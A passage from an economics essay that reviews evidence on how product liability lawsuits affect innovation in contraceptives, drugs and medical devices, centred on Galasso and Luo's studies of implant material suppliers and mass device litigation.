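Lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield did little to help better IUDs, as may also have happened with the safer whooping cough vaccine. Plaintiffs and insurers treated all IUDs alike, so the injuries from the Dalkon Shield made its competitors more expensive to sell.

Seven of the nine large American drug companies that had entered contraceptive research since the 1950s had also left it by the mid-1990s. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Developing New Contraceptives* (1990) warned that the United States lagged behind Europe and even some developing countries. According to Viscusi, it concluded that the country was a decade behind, partly because of the chilling effect of liability.

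Liability was only part of the explanation, because regulation was an obvious rival cause. A chapter of the same report, *Regulation and Contraceptive Development*, describes how the FDA used to require tests lasting up to seven years in beagles and ten years in monkeys, much longer than for other drugs. Many scientists objected to the use of beagles, which are prone to breast tumors. The FDA dropped the ten-year monkey studies and shortened the beagle studies only in 1987. It approved Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection, twenty years after the maker first applied, according to *Tort Liability and the Availability of Contraceptive Drugs and Devices*. The politics of abortion also discouraged companies, and any new product had to compete with pills that already worked well.

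The comparison with Europe is also difficult to interpret, because a German company that sells a contraceptive in America faces American lawsuits, and an American company can sell in Germany. Liability therefore more easily explains why American women had fewer products to choose from than why the laboratories were in Europe. It could still affect where research happens if American companies depend more on American sales, or if lawsuits at home threaten the whole firm.

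Norplant, a hormone implant, provides some direct evidence of how lawsuits affect company decisions. It reached the American market in 1990 as the first completely new contraceptive there in 20 years, and hundreds of lawsuits followed. A spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Wyeth, told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that the company was taking litigation into account in deciding whether to launch a successor in the United States. Segal adds that the bad publicity led a European company to abandon a partnership to develop another implant and that Wyeth postponed Norplant's launch in France. Neither Wyeth nor Segal was neutral, but a company has little to gain by admitting that it may not launch a product. The history of contraceptives makes it likely that litigation discouraged innovation, but it doesn't show how much of the decline litigation caused.

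### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a clinical trial linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. In November 2007 it agreed to set up a $4.85bn fund for patients who had suffered a heart attack or the most common kind of stroke while taking it. Unlike the Bendectin suits, these claims had good scientific evidence behind them, and the money went to people with injuries that the evidence linked to the drug.

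Supporters of liability can fairly cite Vioxx as a case where the system compensated people for real harm. It is weaker evidence that liability makes drugs safer, because the prospect of lawsuits had not kept Vioxx off the market. A settlement of that size might well make other companies investigate and disclose heart risks sooner, but finding out would require studying those companies. Heart attacks are common among older people, so the fund must also have paid some patients who would have had one without the drug.

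### Famous cases and the average drug

Bendectin is famous because a useful drug left the market, and Vioxx because a dangerous one sold well. The public rarely hears about a drug that a company dropped before human trials because its lawyers were nervous, or about a side effect found early because the lawyers insisted on another study. Famous cases also can't show how often liability has such effects, because they leave out the drugs that stayed on the market, attracted few claims and changed very little because of them.

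Jaffe cites a RAND analysis of the surge in federal drug suits during the 1980s, in which two products, the Dalkon Shield and Bendectin, accounted for 60% of cases. Legal and insurance costs came to 90% of Bendectin's sales, and one year's defense of the Copper-7 came to about 14% of its sales. For the industry as a whole, *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) puts the figure at 2.26% of drug sales between 2002 and 2008. That estimate covers only charges beyond what companies had already set aside, and it includes some disputes unrelated to injuries. Even so, it is far below the figures for Bendectin and the Copper-7. If modest liability encourages research and very heavy liability suppresses it, as Viscusi and Moore's results suggest, then Bendectin is a poor guide to the typical drug.

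Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, combined published evidence with simulations and interviews at three major drug companies. Garber found that liability encouraged companies to invest in safer medical devices, but also led them to withdraw products that the medical community generally considered beneficial. The effects on prices and innovation were mixed. Much depended on how likely managers thought a lawsuit was and how damaging they expected it to be.

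Twenty years later, *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* (Garber, 2013) reviewed the evidence again and added histories of later mass lawsuits, including those over Vioxx and the diet pills known as fen-phen. Almost all the plausible examples of lost products and higher prices dated from before 1990, although lawsuits with thousands of claimants continued through the 1990s and 2000s. Courts may have become better at rejecting weak science, or companies better at managing lawsuits. Companies may also have been abandoning risky drugs earlier, when no outsider would notice. Garber thought liability tends to discourage companies from hiding safety information from the FDA and doctors, but also encourages ineffective warnings. Garber concluded that nobody can determine whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs.

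### Drug prices in Canada and the United States

Prices are easier to measure than abandoned research. Richard Manning had compared vaccine prices to estimate the cost of lawsuits, and he used a similar method for ordinary drugs. *Products Liability and Prescription Drug Prices in Canada and the United States* (Manning 1997) found that the price gap between the two countries was larger for drugs with more lawsuits or greater risks. An earlier working paper with the same title reported that identical drugs cost on average 69% more in the United States than in Canada, with a median gap of 43%. After adjusting for liability, the average gap fell to 36% and the median to 33%.

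The average fell by 33 percentage points and the median by only 10, so liability affected the prices of some drugs very heavily and the price of the typical drug much less. This fits the fact that lawsuits cluster around a few products.

Canada also controls drug prices, which complicates the comparison. The Cato Institute describes rules that limit price increases for existing patented drugs to the rate of inflation and cap the price of any patented drug at the highest price in a group of seven other countries. Such controls would widen the price gap for every drug, but they can explain Manning's result only if they held prices down most for the drugs that attracted lawsuits. They may have done so to some extent, because if the American price of a risky drug rose quickly for any reason, the controls would have kept the Canadian price from rising as quickly.

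A higher price may be justified if it covers the harm a drug causes, but Manning's estimates do not separate that cost from legal fees or payments for injuries the drug did not cause.

### When one state raises a national company's liability

Drug companies sell nationally, but each state has its own liability law. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues argue that this mismatch can reverse the usual effect of liability, so that prescriptions rise in a state that makes drug companies pay more.

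In their model, a drug costs c to make and causes expected harm h per prescription. The company pays a share of that harm, which is a in one particular state and ā on average across all states. The doctor who prescribed the drug is liable for the rest. Because the company charges one national price, it builds in its average liability, and the price is c + āh. The price plus the doctor's own expected liability in the state is then

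c + āh + (1 − a)h = c + h + (ā − a)h.

If every state divides the harm the same way, the last term disappears and the total equals the drug's true cost, c + h. In a state that puts an unusually large share of the harm on the company, the total is below that cost.

Suppose a prescription costs $20 to supply and causes $10 of expected harm, and in every state the company and the doctor each pay for half of that harm. The national price is $25 and the doctor expects to pay another $5, for a total of $30. If one small state raises the company's share to 80%, the national price hardly changes, but doctors in that state expect to pay only $2, so the total cost of prescribing there falls to about $27. If every state made the same change, the price would rise to $28 and the total would return to $30.

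Liability shifts from doctors to drug companies through deals between patients and doctors. A patient's lawyer often sues both the doctor and the drug company, partly because suing a local doctor helps keep the case in state court. The doctor's best defense is that the company's warning was inadequate, which is also what the patient needs to prove against the company. Lawyers therefore let doctors pay little or nothing in return for their testimony. These deals are worth more where juries can award large punitive damages against the company. In 2005, for example, a Texas jury awarded more than $250m to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx, but the state's cap on punitive damages limited what she could receive to $26m.

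Helland and colleagues tested the theory on insurance records for 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007, comparing states that changed their caps on damages with states that did not. They first checked that the caps shifted liability. When a state capped punitive damages, which protects drug companies, doctors' payments in medication-error cases rose by 13–14%, while their payments in other malpractice cases did not change.

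They then found that where doctors had no cap on their liability for pain and suffering, prescriptions were more than 20% higher if companies faced unlimited punitive damages. Where doctors had less liability to shed because it was already capped, the effect was not statistically significant. In the published article, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020) describe prescribing in the capped states as falling.

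The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. Punitive damages featured in only 4% of the trials over drugs in the data, and it would be surprising if a change in such a remote risk led doctors to write a fifth more prescriptions of every kind. An unadjusted comparison of states gives a difference of 7.4%. Few states changed their laws during the period, and some, such as Mississippi in 2003, changed both caps at once, which makes the separate effects harder to identify.

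The study also measures prescriptions rather than injuries, and many of the extra prescriptions may have helped patients. For drugs that carried a "black box", the FDA's most prominent warning, the increase was about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 25% for other drugs. Helland and colleagues expected a smaller effect for black-box drugs, because doctors can shift less liability onto a company that has disclosed a risk. Still, the evidence of extra prescribing is weakest for the drugs with the most serious known risks.

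This comparison, like the state comparisons of accidental deaths, reveals little about what national companies do, so it cannot show how liability affects the invention of drugs.

### Liability and new drugs

Causal evidence on that last question is thin. *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events* comes close, but it concerns regulation. It estimates that companies lose an average of $569m to $882m when a drug's label changes because of a safety problem. Lost sales of the drug itself explain only $186m, and the paper attributes the rest to a decline in future innovation. Some of it could equally be the cost of expected lawsuits, since patients can learn from a new warning that they may have a claim. More direct evidence on lawsuits and new products comes from medical devices, where Galasso and Luo could compare companies and technologies before and after litigation began.

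## Medical implants: when suppliers of materials were sued

Galasso and Luo found an unusually clear comparison of this kind in medical implants such as artificial hips, heart valves and pacemakers. Most of the damage came from lawsuits against chemical companies that sold plastics to the implant makers but had no part in designing the implants.

### Vitek and DuPont

In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the temporomandibular joint, which connects the jaw to the skull. Its implant won FDA approval in 1983 and was popular with surgeons. A few years later, surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking into fragments and the surrounding bone was wasting away. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons to stop using the implants, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

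Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the Teflon in the implants. According to Galasso and Luo, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40m. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total sales for jaw implants came to a few thousand dollars.

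The House Judiciary Committee's report *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) gives lower figures for DuPont, with sales of under $100 and legal costs of several million dollars. The sales figure may cover only the implants of people who sued, since those 1,605 implants would have held about $80 of material. On either account, DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from the material.

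American courts generally don't hold a supplier liable when another company turns a sound material into a dangerous product. One federal appeals court explained that a duty to warn patients would force the supplier to "retain an expert in every finished product manufacturer's line of business". DuPont had relied on this rule since the 1950s, telling implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers had to judge the safety of their own products. The rule protected DuPont from damages, but the company still had to pay to defend itself.

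Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Patients also sued its parent companies, Dow Chemical and Corning, along with General Electric and Union Carbide. The House committee reported that by 1998 several major studies had found no significant connection between silicone gel implants and connective tissue disease.

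Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it would do the same within about a year, citing the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with them. It would still sell material for temporary implants, but only under contracts that dealt with the legal risk. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted implant makers to promise to cover any legal costs and prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

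Besides jaw and breast implants, these decisions affected sutures, pacemakers and heart valves, which use the same materials. An executive at Medtronic, a large device maker, said that even some computer chip manufacturers had refused to sell chips for implants.

### Why a supplier drops a market

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a model of one supplier and two markets. Market A is implants, and market B is every other use of the material. At a price p, implant makers buy 1 − p units and the other industries buy θ(1 − p), where θ is the size of market B relative to market A. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold for implants brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l, which includes legal fees, managers' time and the burden of uncertainty. The supplier earns

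(p − l)(1 − p)

from implants, and its best price is p = (1 + l)/2.

Each implant maker that buys the material develops a new product. With no liability, the price is 1/2 and half the potential implant makers go ahead. If l is 1/2, the price rises to 3/4 and only a quarter go ahead. Once l reaches 1, the most any implant maker would pay, the supplier can't make money at any price and leaves the market. Innovation in implants then stops, although in the model nobody has sued an implant maker.

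The supplier has almost no reason to cut its own research on materials, because leaving the implant market barely reduces its profit. It earns (1 + θ)/4 when it serves both markets without liability, and θ/4 when it serves only market B, which represents other industries. Implants brought in about 0.005% as much polymer revenue as those industries did, which makes θ about 20,000. Leaving the implant market therefore costs the supplier about one part in 20,000 of its profit.

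It is less clear that liability exceeded the most an implant maker would pay for the material. If DuPont sold $3,000 of material for 60,000 jaw implants, its $40m legal bill comes to about $670 per implant. The jaw implants were a disastrous product, and a good artificial hip or heart valve is worth far more than $670 to a patient. But in the early 1990s suppliers couldn't know that DuPont would win every trial.

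Implant makers could have taken on their suppliers' legal risk by contract, and some did. Galasso and Luo give several reasons why this often failed. For a supplier, negotiating with many small buyers probably cost more than the sales were worth, and the two sides had to agree on the size of a risk that nobody could estimate. A promise to cover legal costs is also worth little from a company that might go bankrupt, as Vitek did.

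There is a reasonable case for making suppliers pay when an implant maker is too small to pay for the harm it causes, but only if suppliers can tell which makers are dangerous. They will then charge those makers more or refuse to deal with them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one implant maker in ten will cause $10m of harm that it can't pay for. A supplier that can identify this maker will turn it away and keep the other nine as customers. Otherwise, the supplier expects to lose an average of $1m per maker, and will turn all ten away if each brings in less than that.

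DuPont also couldn't respond to the lawsuits by making jaw implants safer, because Vitek designed them. In *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (2023), Galasso and Luo treat the implant episode as one circumstance in which liability holds back innovation, but stress that device makers can often respond by developing safer technology, such as syringes with retractable needles. Their 2024 study found that lawsuits against device makers do seem to have led to safer devices. For material suppliers, liability made selling to implant makers more expensive and offered almost no reward for improving safety.

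### Implant patents after 1990

To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo studied 46,645 American medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. The patent office sorts these into about 2,700 narrow technical classes. They used a computer program to search each patent's text for signs that it concerned an implant, and counted a class as an implant class if at least 80% of its patents did. About a tenth of the classes qualified. They left out the classes for jaw and breast implants, where patients' fears and lawsuits against the makers would have affected innovation most directly.

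In a 2019 draft of their study, Galasso and Luo estimated that implant classes had 36% fewer patents from 1990 onward than if they had kept pace with other medical devices. They published the study in 2022, and the estimates in its online appendix are mostly close to those in the draft.

The averages in the draft imply that implant patenting rose after 1990, but by less than patenting of other devices, so the 36% is a decline relative to those devices rather than an actual drop.

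| Patents per class per year | 1985–89 | 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Other medical devices | 1.17 | 2.06 |
| Implants | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Implants, if they had gained as many patents as other devices | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| Implants, if they had grown by the same percentage as other devices | 0.65 | 1.14 |

The 36% figure comes from comparing 0.98 with 1.54. This comparison is valid only if implant classes would otherwise have gained as many patents as other classes, despite starting from a much lower base. If they would have grown by the same percentage, the shortfall is only about 14%. The similar trends before 1990 lend some support to the first assumption. But Galasso and Luo also ran two percentage-based models, whose results in the published appendix imply shortfalls of about 14% and 27%. The 14% estimate is only marginally significant. It is fairly safe to conclude that implant innovation fell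 behind, but 36% is best read as the upper end of a range.

The shortfall affected both small and large companies, and both patents that later inventors cited often and those they rarely cited. The six companies with the most patents had the smallest shortfall, at about 18% of average patenting. They could more easily offer suppliers insurance or buy materials abroad.

Little of the shortfall came from companies moving engineers from implants to other devices. When Galasso and Luo excluded every company that patented in both fields, the estimate shrank by only 17%. They also found a similar result when they used drug patents as the comparison group, where such moves are much rarer.

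FDA records show the same pattern at a later stage, when companies apply to sell a device. Galasso and Luo counted applications in the agency's highest-risk class, again leaving out jaw and breast implants. In their preferred estimate, each type of implant had 0.14 fewer applications a year after 1990 than it would otherwise have had, a fall of 50%. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 36%, and it rests on the same assumption about growth.

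### Evidence that the loss of materials was the cause

Even without a shortage of materials, the failures of jaw and breast implants could have reduced innovation by frightening patients or making implant makers afraid of being sued. Galasso and Luo found no relative fall in the number of implant operations after 1990, which makes a collapse in demand unlikely.

Foreign implant makers also faced lawsuits over implants they sold in America, so comparing them with American makers helps to separate the loss of materials from the fear of lawsuits. The foreign makers' suppliers, many of which had few American assets to lose, were more reluctant to deal with American implant makers, and Congress later found that some had refused to sell to American makers. After 1990, implant patents by American companies fell behind by about 0.45 per class each year, compared with about 0.11 for foreign companies.

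Part of this gap arises because foreign companies had fewer patents to begin with. They held 28% of the device patents with a known owner. If their share of implant patents was the same, their shortfall relative to their number of patents was about 60% as large as the Americans'. Galasso and Luo report that the difference remains when they use logarithms, which largely adjust for size. They also found no clear fall in the implant patents that applicants from outside America obtained in Britain, France and Germany.

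Implant classes that relied heavily on polymers lost about 0.39 more patents a year than other implant classes. The classification is rough, but a shortage of polymers would produce this pattern.

The timing fits the supply explanation less well, because the shortfall was already statistically significant in 1990, before Dow Chemical or DuPont had stopped selling. Implant makers may have seen the shortage coming, but it is more likely that fear of being sued themselves also contributed. Patents with more citations, which tend to be more valuable, fit the supply explanation better. Outside the six largest companies, they show no clear shortfall until 1992–93. The loss of materials was probably the main cause from then on, and a weaker one in the first two years.

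The model also predicts that the suppliers' own research would barely change. Galasso and Luo found no decline in patents on the polymers that implant makers used, and their estimate rules out a fall of more than about a fifth. They found no decline at DuPont either, but DuPont had so few patents in each class that the data can't rule out even a complete halt.

### The value of the missing implants

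Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost patients, doctors, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1bn a year. They start with the fall of 0.14 FDA applications for each type of implant, or about 16 fewer new devices a year. They assign about half of these to four common kinds: artificial hips, artificial knees, pacemakers and heart catheters.

They then value each missing device using estimates by the health economists Matthew Grennan and Ashley Swanson of how much an additional choice of device is worth. For hip replacements, this is $8,165 per operation. Surgeons performed about 127,000 hip replacements in 1992, so one more model of hip implant would have been worth about $1bn a year. The total for all four kinds of device is $20.3bn a year if every hospital would have considered every new device. It falls to $11.9bn if 56–91% of hospitals would have considered them, as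 Grennan and Swanson found for these kinds, and to $4.1bn if only 20% would have.

The true figure could be below even the lowest estimate, because only the assumed share of hospitals is conservative. Replacing the 50% fall in FDA applications with the 36% fall in patents would reduce the estimate to about $2.8bn. Around 70% of the total comes from heart catheters, which doctors usually remove at the end of a procedure, but suppliers mainly refused to provide materials for permanent implants. The values per operation come from 2009–2015, when implants may have been better or one more choice may have mattered less. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out about half of the missing devices. Galasso and Luo call it illustrative.

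The biggest omission is the harm the missing implants would have caused. The estimates of value include some of the expected cost of failures, because doctors and hospitals consider their own legal risks when choosing a device. But they can't include dangers nobody has noticed yet. In 1985 the same method would have counted Vitek's jaw implant as a benefit to patients, since it had FDA approval and surgeons were eager to use it.

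It is unknown whether the withdrawals prevented another such disaster. Suppliers stopped selling to both careful and careless implant makers, so there is little reason to think the missing implants would have been much more dangerous than those that reached patients. If they weren't, their benefits would probably have outweighed their harm, as seems to be true of most implants, but nobody has measured this.

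### The 1998 Act and the recovery

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects companies that supply materials or parts for implants. A supplier is liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it delivered did not meet the agreed specifications. It can ask the court to dismiss the case early, usually before the plaintiff can demand its documents and testimony. The plaintiff must normally sue the implant's manufacturer too.

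After a judgment against the manufacturer, a court can bring a supplier back into the case if it finds that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the injury. When a patient asks for this, the court must also find that the other defendants are unlikely to pay the full damages. The Act doesn't apply to claims over silicone gel breast implants.

Suppliers mainly saved on legal costs, because they had not been paying damages. The House committee could not find a final judgment against any supplier. President Clinton (1998), who had vetoed a much broader product liability bill two years earlier, said in *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* that suppliers feared their defense costs would far outweigh their profits.

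Opponents on the House committee argued that there was no shortage. A 1997 register of medical devices still listed several manufacturers for almost every implant that was supposedly at risk. This shows that existing products were still on sale, but not whether a lack of materials kept new ones from being developed. Implant makers had stockpiled materials and were keeping them for current products. The head of one company asked Congress how it could spare any for research when surgeons needed its products "to save a life today".

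The opponents' argument about safety was stronger. The FDA rarely regulates raw materials, so the threat of lawsuits gave suppliers a reason to test what they sold. The Act keeps some of this incentive, but a patient who suspects negligence must first win a case against the manufacturer without access to most of the supplier's records.

Implant patenting by American companies stayed low relative to other devices until the end of the 1990s, began to recover in 2000, and was back to its old relative level by 2002. It did not then rise above that level, as it might have if companies had merely postponed their inventions, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the earlier shortfall was a real loss.

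They present the recovery as suggestive evidence and do not claim that the Act caused it. Implant makers had also spent these years finding other materials and offering suppliers better insurance and contracts, and DuPont's victories in court may have reassured suppliers. The Act probably helped, because it directly addressed the cost that had driven suppliers away, and courts sided with the supplier in all five cases that tested it over the next 18 years. How much of the recovery the Act caused is unknown.

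### Where the same thing could happen

Galasso and Luo expect large suppliers to abandon other risky markets when two conditions hold. First, the likelihood and size of the harm are hard to predict, so it is difficult to set a price or write a contract that covers the risk. Second, many of the companies developing new products are small and likely to go bankrupt when claims exceed what they are worth, which leaves the supplier as the only defendant able to pay. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence and robotics as fields where both conditions may hold. In AI, the company in DuPont's position could be one that supplies a model to many smaller businesses.

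They expect the problem to be smaller in industries such as drugs and commercial aviation, where regulators test products in advance and federal law blocks some state lawsuits. Their model also implies that a supplier is less likely to leave a market that provides much of its income. DuPont gave up only about 1/20,000 of its polymer business. If implants had been as large as all its other markets combined, leaving would have cost it half its profit, so it would have had a much stronger reason to stay and manage the risk.

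## Medical devices: lawsuits against makers and damage caps for doctors

Unlike suppliers of implant materials, device makers design the products they are sued over, so lawsuits might lead them to improve a dangerous device instead of abandoning it. Galasso and Luo tested this in their 2024 working paper *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, the first large-sample study of how lawsuits aimed directly at producers affect innovation. Luo's *Working Papers* page lists a June 2025 revision, and the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published the study in 2026, so the final estimates may differ somewhat from the working paper's.

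### New devices during a mass lawsuit

A lawsuit could speed up a company's next product because the old device becomes more expensive to keep selling, and buyers who have heard about the injuries may pay more for a safer one. But lawsuits take money and managers' time, and a company may wait to invest until it knows what standard the courts will apply.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They divided the market into 2,089 narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves, and recorded whether each company applied to the FDA to sell a new device in each category each year. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most others go through a lighter review, which only requires the company to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's records for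 these years contain about 87,000 applications for the lighter review and only 888 original applications for premarket approval, so the study mostly measures modest improvements rather than breakthroughs.

The lawsuits come from multidistrict litigation, which brings similar cases from across the federal courts before a single judge. Galasso and Luo matched 37 of these mass lawsuits, with 215,483 individual cases, to 16 of the 45 companies. In the categories where a company was a defendant at some point, it applied to sell a new device in 37% of the years without active litigation. During litigation, that share fell by about 16 percentage points, or roughly 40%. Few categories attracted mass lawsuits, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 18% to 66%.

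A mass lawsuit typically lasts about seven years. At the normal rate, a company would apply for a new device in the category in about 2.6 of those years, and at the reduced rate in about 1.5. So on average, a defendant applies in about one fewer year over the course of a mass lawsuit.

| Company and device category | Change in the yearly chance of an application |
|---|---|
| Defendant, category in the lawsuit | −16 points |
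| Other companies, same category | −6 points |
| Defendant, most similar categories | −2 points (not significant) |
| Defendant, less similar categories in the same medical specialty | +5 points |
| Defendant, other specialties | +1 point (not significant) |

Galasso and Luo emphasize that the damage stayed within the category. This is reassuring about the defendants' other products, though the estimate for the most similar categories is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 6 points. The increase elsewhere in the specialty suggests that some companies moved engineers and money to devices that weren't facing lawsuits.

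The effect on competitors is more worrying than it looks, because in a category with three or more competitors, their combined loss of applications would exceed the defendant's. The drop may also be proportionally large, since companies across the whole sample applied in only 11% of years. If competitors started from that rate, a drop of 6 points would cut their applications by about half. Product recalls seem to have the opposite effect. Galasso and Luo cite a study which found that a company's competitors introduced more devices after it recalled one. Lawsuits evidently deter competitors in a way that recalls don't, perhaps because competitors expect to be sued next.

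### Waiting for the lawsuit to end

Defendants' applications fell soon after a lawsuit began, stayed low until it ended, and were close to normal from the second year afterward. The slowdown lasted as long as the litigation in both short and long lawsuits. If defendants had only needed time to develop something safer, their applications should have started to recover before a long lawsuit ended.

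More likely, defendants were waiting for the litigation to end. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they worried plaintiffs would use a redesign against them. Car engineers and the ignition maker Unison had the same worry decades earlier. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

Losing in court was not the main cause of the slowdown, since defendants lost only 8% of the mass lawsuits. They won about 21%, and most of the rest settled without a court finding. The slowdown was somewhat milder for winners and worse for losers, but the differences were not statistically significant. There were too few verdicts to measure how much winning helps.

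Galasso and Luo suggest a time limit on mass proceedings, which would shorten the delay. A stricter rule against using redesigns as evidence would address the cause more directly. State courts differ on whether to admit such evidence, but plaintiffs' lawyers can also use a redesign in other ways.

Defendants' patenting didn't slow during the litigation. In one model, their patents in the affected technologies rose by about 64%. Device categories match patent classes only roughly, and the lawsuits may not have caused the increase, because lawsuits may be more common in technologies that are growing anyway. Still, defendants seem to have kept inventing while they delayed new products.

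Most of these companies were large and could rely on other products during a lawsuit. Small companies often can't, and Galasso and Luo note elsewhere that product liability litigation can threaten their existence.

### Are the lawsuits the cause?

A faulty device could lead to both lawsuits and a pause in new products. The company might stop to investigate the fault, or doctors might lose confidence in the whole category. In either case, applications would fall even if nobody sued.

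Galasso and Luo first tried to rule this out by controlling for the number of injury reports and recalls, which hardly changed the estimate. In a stricter test, they compared each company's litigated devices with the same company's most closely related devices in the same year. The fall shrank to about 10 points and was only marginally significant. Wider trouble in the technology may therefore explain part of the slowdown, although the test also discards more than half the data.

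They then used the injury database that the FDA kept from the public. Companies and hospitals must report injuries to the agency. It normally publishes the reports, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for possible cases. In the 1990s the agency was receiving thousands of reports a month and had about 15 people to review them. From 1999 it let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. The summaries didn't fit the format of the public database, so the FDA didn't publish them. By 2019, when Kaiser Health News revealed the program, the FDA had collected 5.8 million reports through it, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period.

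An extra thousand public reports raised the yearly chance of litigation by about 0.4 percentage points, while an extra thousand hidden reports made no difference. Some devices therefore escaped lawsuits because lawyers couldn't see the reports, not because the devices were safer. This let Galasso and Luo compare devices with similar numbers of injuries but different chances of a lawsuit. Companies again introduced fewer new devices where lawsuits were more likely.

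Companies partly chose which reports to send to the hidden system. To avoid relying on that choice, Galasso and Luo repeated the analysis using differences in which companies the FDA had initially told about the program, and found a result in the same direction.

The method assumes that hiding the reports affected new products only by preventing lawsuits. But doctors could also read the public database, and if they avoided devices with many reports there, lost sales could have discouraged new products even without a lawsuit.

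Galasso and Luo also studied *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 decision in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts state claims over features of a device that the FDA has already examined for premarket approval, usually its design. Devices that went through the FDA's lighter review got no protection, because being equivalent to an older device does not show that a device is safe. Courts still use the decision to end cases without a trial. A federal court in New York did so on preemption grounds in August 2025, in a case against Boston Scientific described by Boranian and Baird, who write for the Drug and Device Law blog.

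The decision protected only some devices, which allowed another comparison. After 2008, the yearly chance of a lawsuit over devices with premarket approval fell by 3 percentage points relative to high-risk devices that had gone through the lighter review. Using only this change in lawsuits, Galasso and Luo again found that lawsuits reduced applications.

These analyses support the direction of the effect but not its size. Their estimates imply that a lawsuit lowers the yearly chance of an application by 109 to 353 percentage points, which is impossible.

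The change after *Riegel* may help explain why defendants wait. For devices with premarket approval, a lawsuit before 2008 reduced the yearly chance of an application by 12 percentage points. After 2008, a lawsuit had almost no effect, though the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits were more often about manufacturing defects. A new design is of little use as evidence in such a case, so the company has less reason to delay it.

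### Expected liability and risky devices

A lawsuit affects a company after something has gone wrong, but the prospect of one can affect what the company chooses to develop, and the two effects may differ. Galasso and Luo point out that if lawsuits did defendants no harm, the threat of being sued would give nobody a reason to be careful. Liability could therefore encourage innovation overall even if the companies that are sued develop fewer new products.

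*Riegel* reduced the liability that makers of high-risk devices could expect. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that FDA approvals in high-risk categories then rose relative to approvals in low-risk ones. Galasso and Luo's formula predicts this if the new devices were riskier than those they replaced, because liability acts as a tax on such devices. The study is evidence that liability had been discouraging some risky devices, but it doesn't show whether patients were better off with more of them. A risky device may save lives that a safer one can't, or it may just injure more people.

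The case for protecting approved devices from lawsuits depends on FDA review keeping them safe instead, as Philipson and colleagues argue. But according to a Cato Institute brief, adverse events fell when the FDA moved some moderate-risk types of device into its lowest-risk class, most of which is exempt from review. They fell most for the most dangerous types. If prior review had been keeping those devices safe, adverse events should have risen. The finding does not apply directly to *Riegel*, which covers only devices that pass the strictest review.

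### Did lawsuits make devices safer?

Galasso and Luo tested this in two ways. First, they counted the injuries and deaths later reported for each company's new devices. Devices introduced during a lawsuit had about 75% fewer such reports than those the same company had introduced in the category before the lawsuit, and devices introduced afterward had about 98% fewer. Second, they measured reports of injury or death as a share of all reports, which include harmless malfunctions. That share was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during a lawsuit and 47 points lower for those introduced afterward.

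These effects are too large to take literally. Injuries and deaths make up only about 36% of reports in the public database, so a typical device's share could not fall by 47 points. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, and a rarely used device will have few reports. They also acknowledge that doctors may have stopped using the devices on their sickest patients, which would make the reports less severe even if the devices were no safer.

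Two other problems could exaggerate the improvement. Lawsuits tend to involve a company's worst devices, so its next one would probably be better even if the company had changed nothing. A lawsuit may also prompt patients and doctors to report injuries from the old device that they would otherwise have ignored.

The other test avoids these problems by looking at what companies invented. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", and classified 6.58% of them as safety patents. During a lawsuit, the share of safety patents in the affected technologies rose by 1.7 percentage points. The chance that a company filed at least one safety patent in a given technology and year rose by 3.1 points, but this increase was only marginally significant. Both measures returned to normal after the lawsuit.

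Searching for words is a crude way to find safety research. A patent on a heart failure treatment could count as a safety patent, for example. Such mistakes would usually make a real effect harder to see, but companies facing lawsuits may also have started describing ordinary inventions as safety improvements, which would make the effect look larger than it was. On balance, lawsuits probably moved research modestly toward safety, but the evidence that patients received safer devices is much weaker.

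### When doctors bear the liability

Patients injured during treatment can also sue the doctor, usually for malpractice, which is a form of negligence. Many states cap what juries can award for pain and suffering. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) studies whether these caps affect the development of new devices.

A doctor who fears being sued has a reason to buy equipment that prevents accidents, but also a reason to avoid a promising treatment that carries more risk. In their model, the value of a technology is again b − rH, but b is now the benefit to the patient and H is the doctor's expected liability from a bad outcome. A cap lowers H, which could change a doctor's choices as follows (the numbers are invented).

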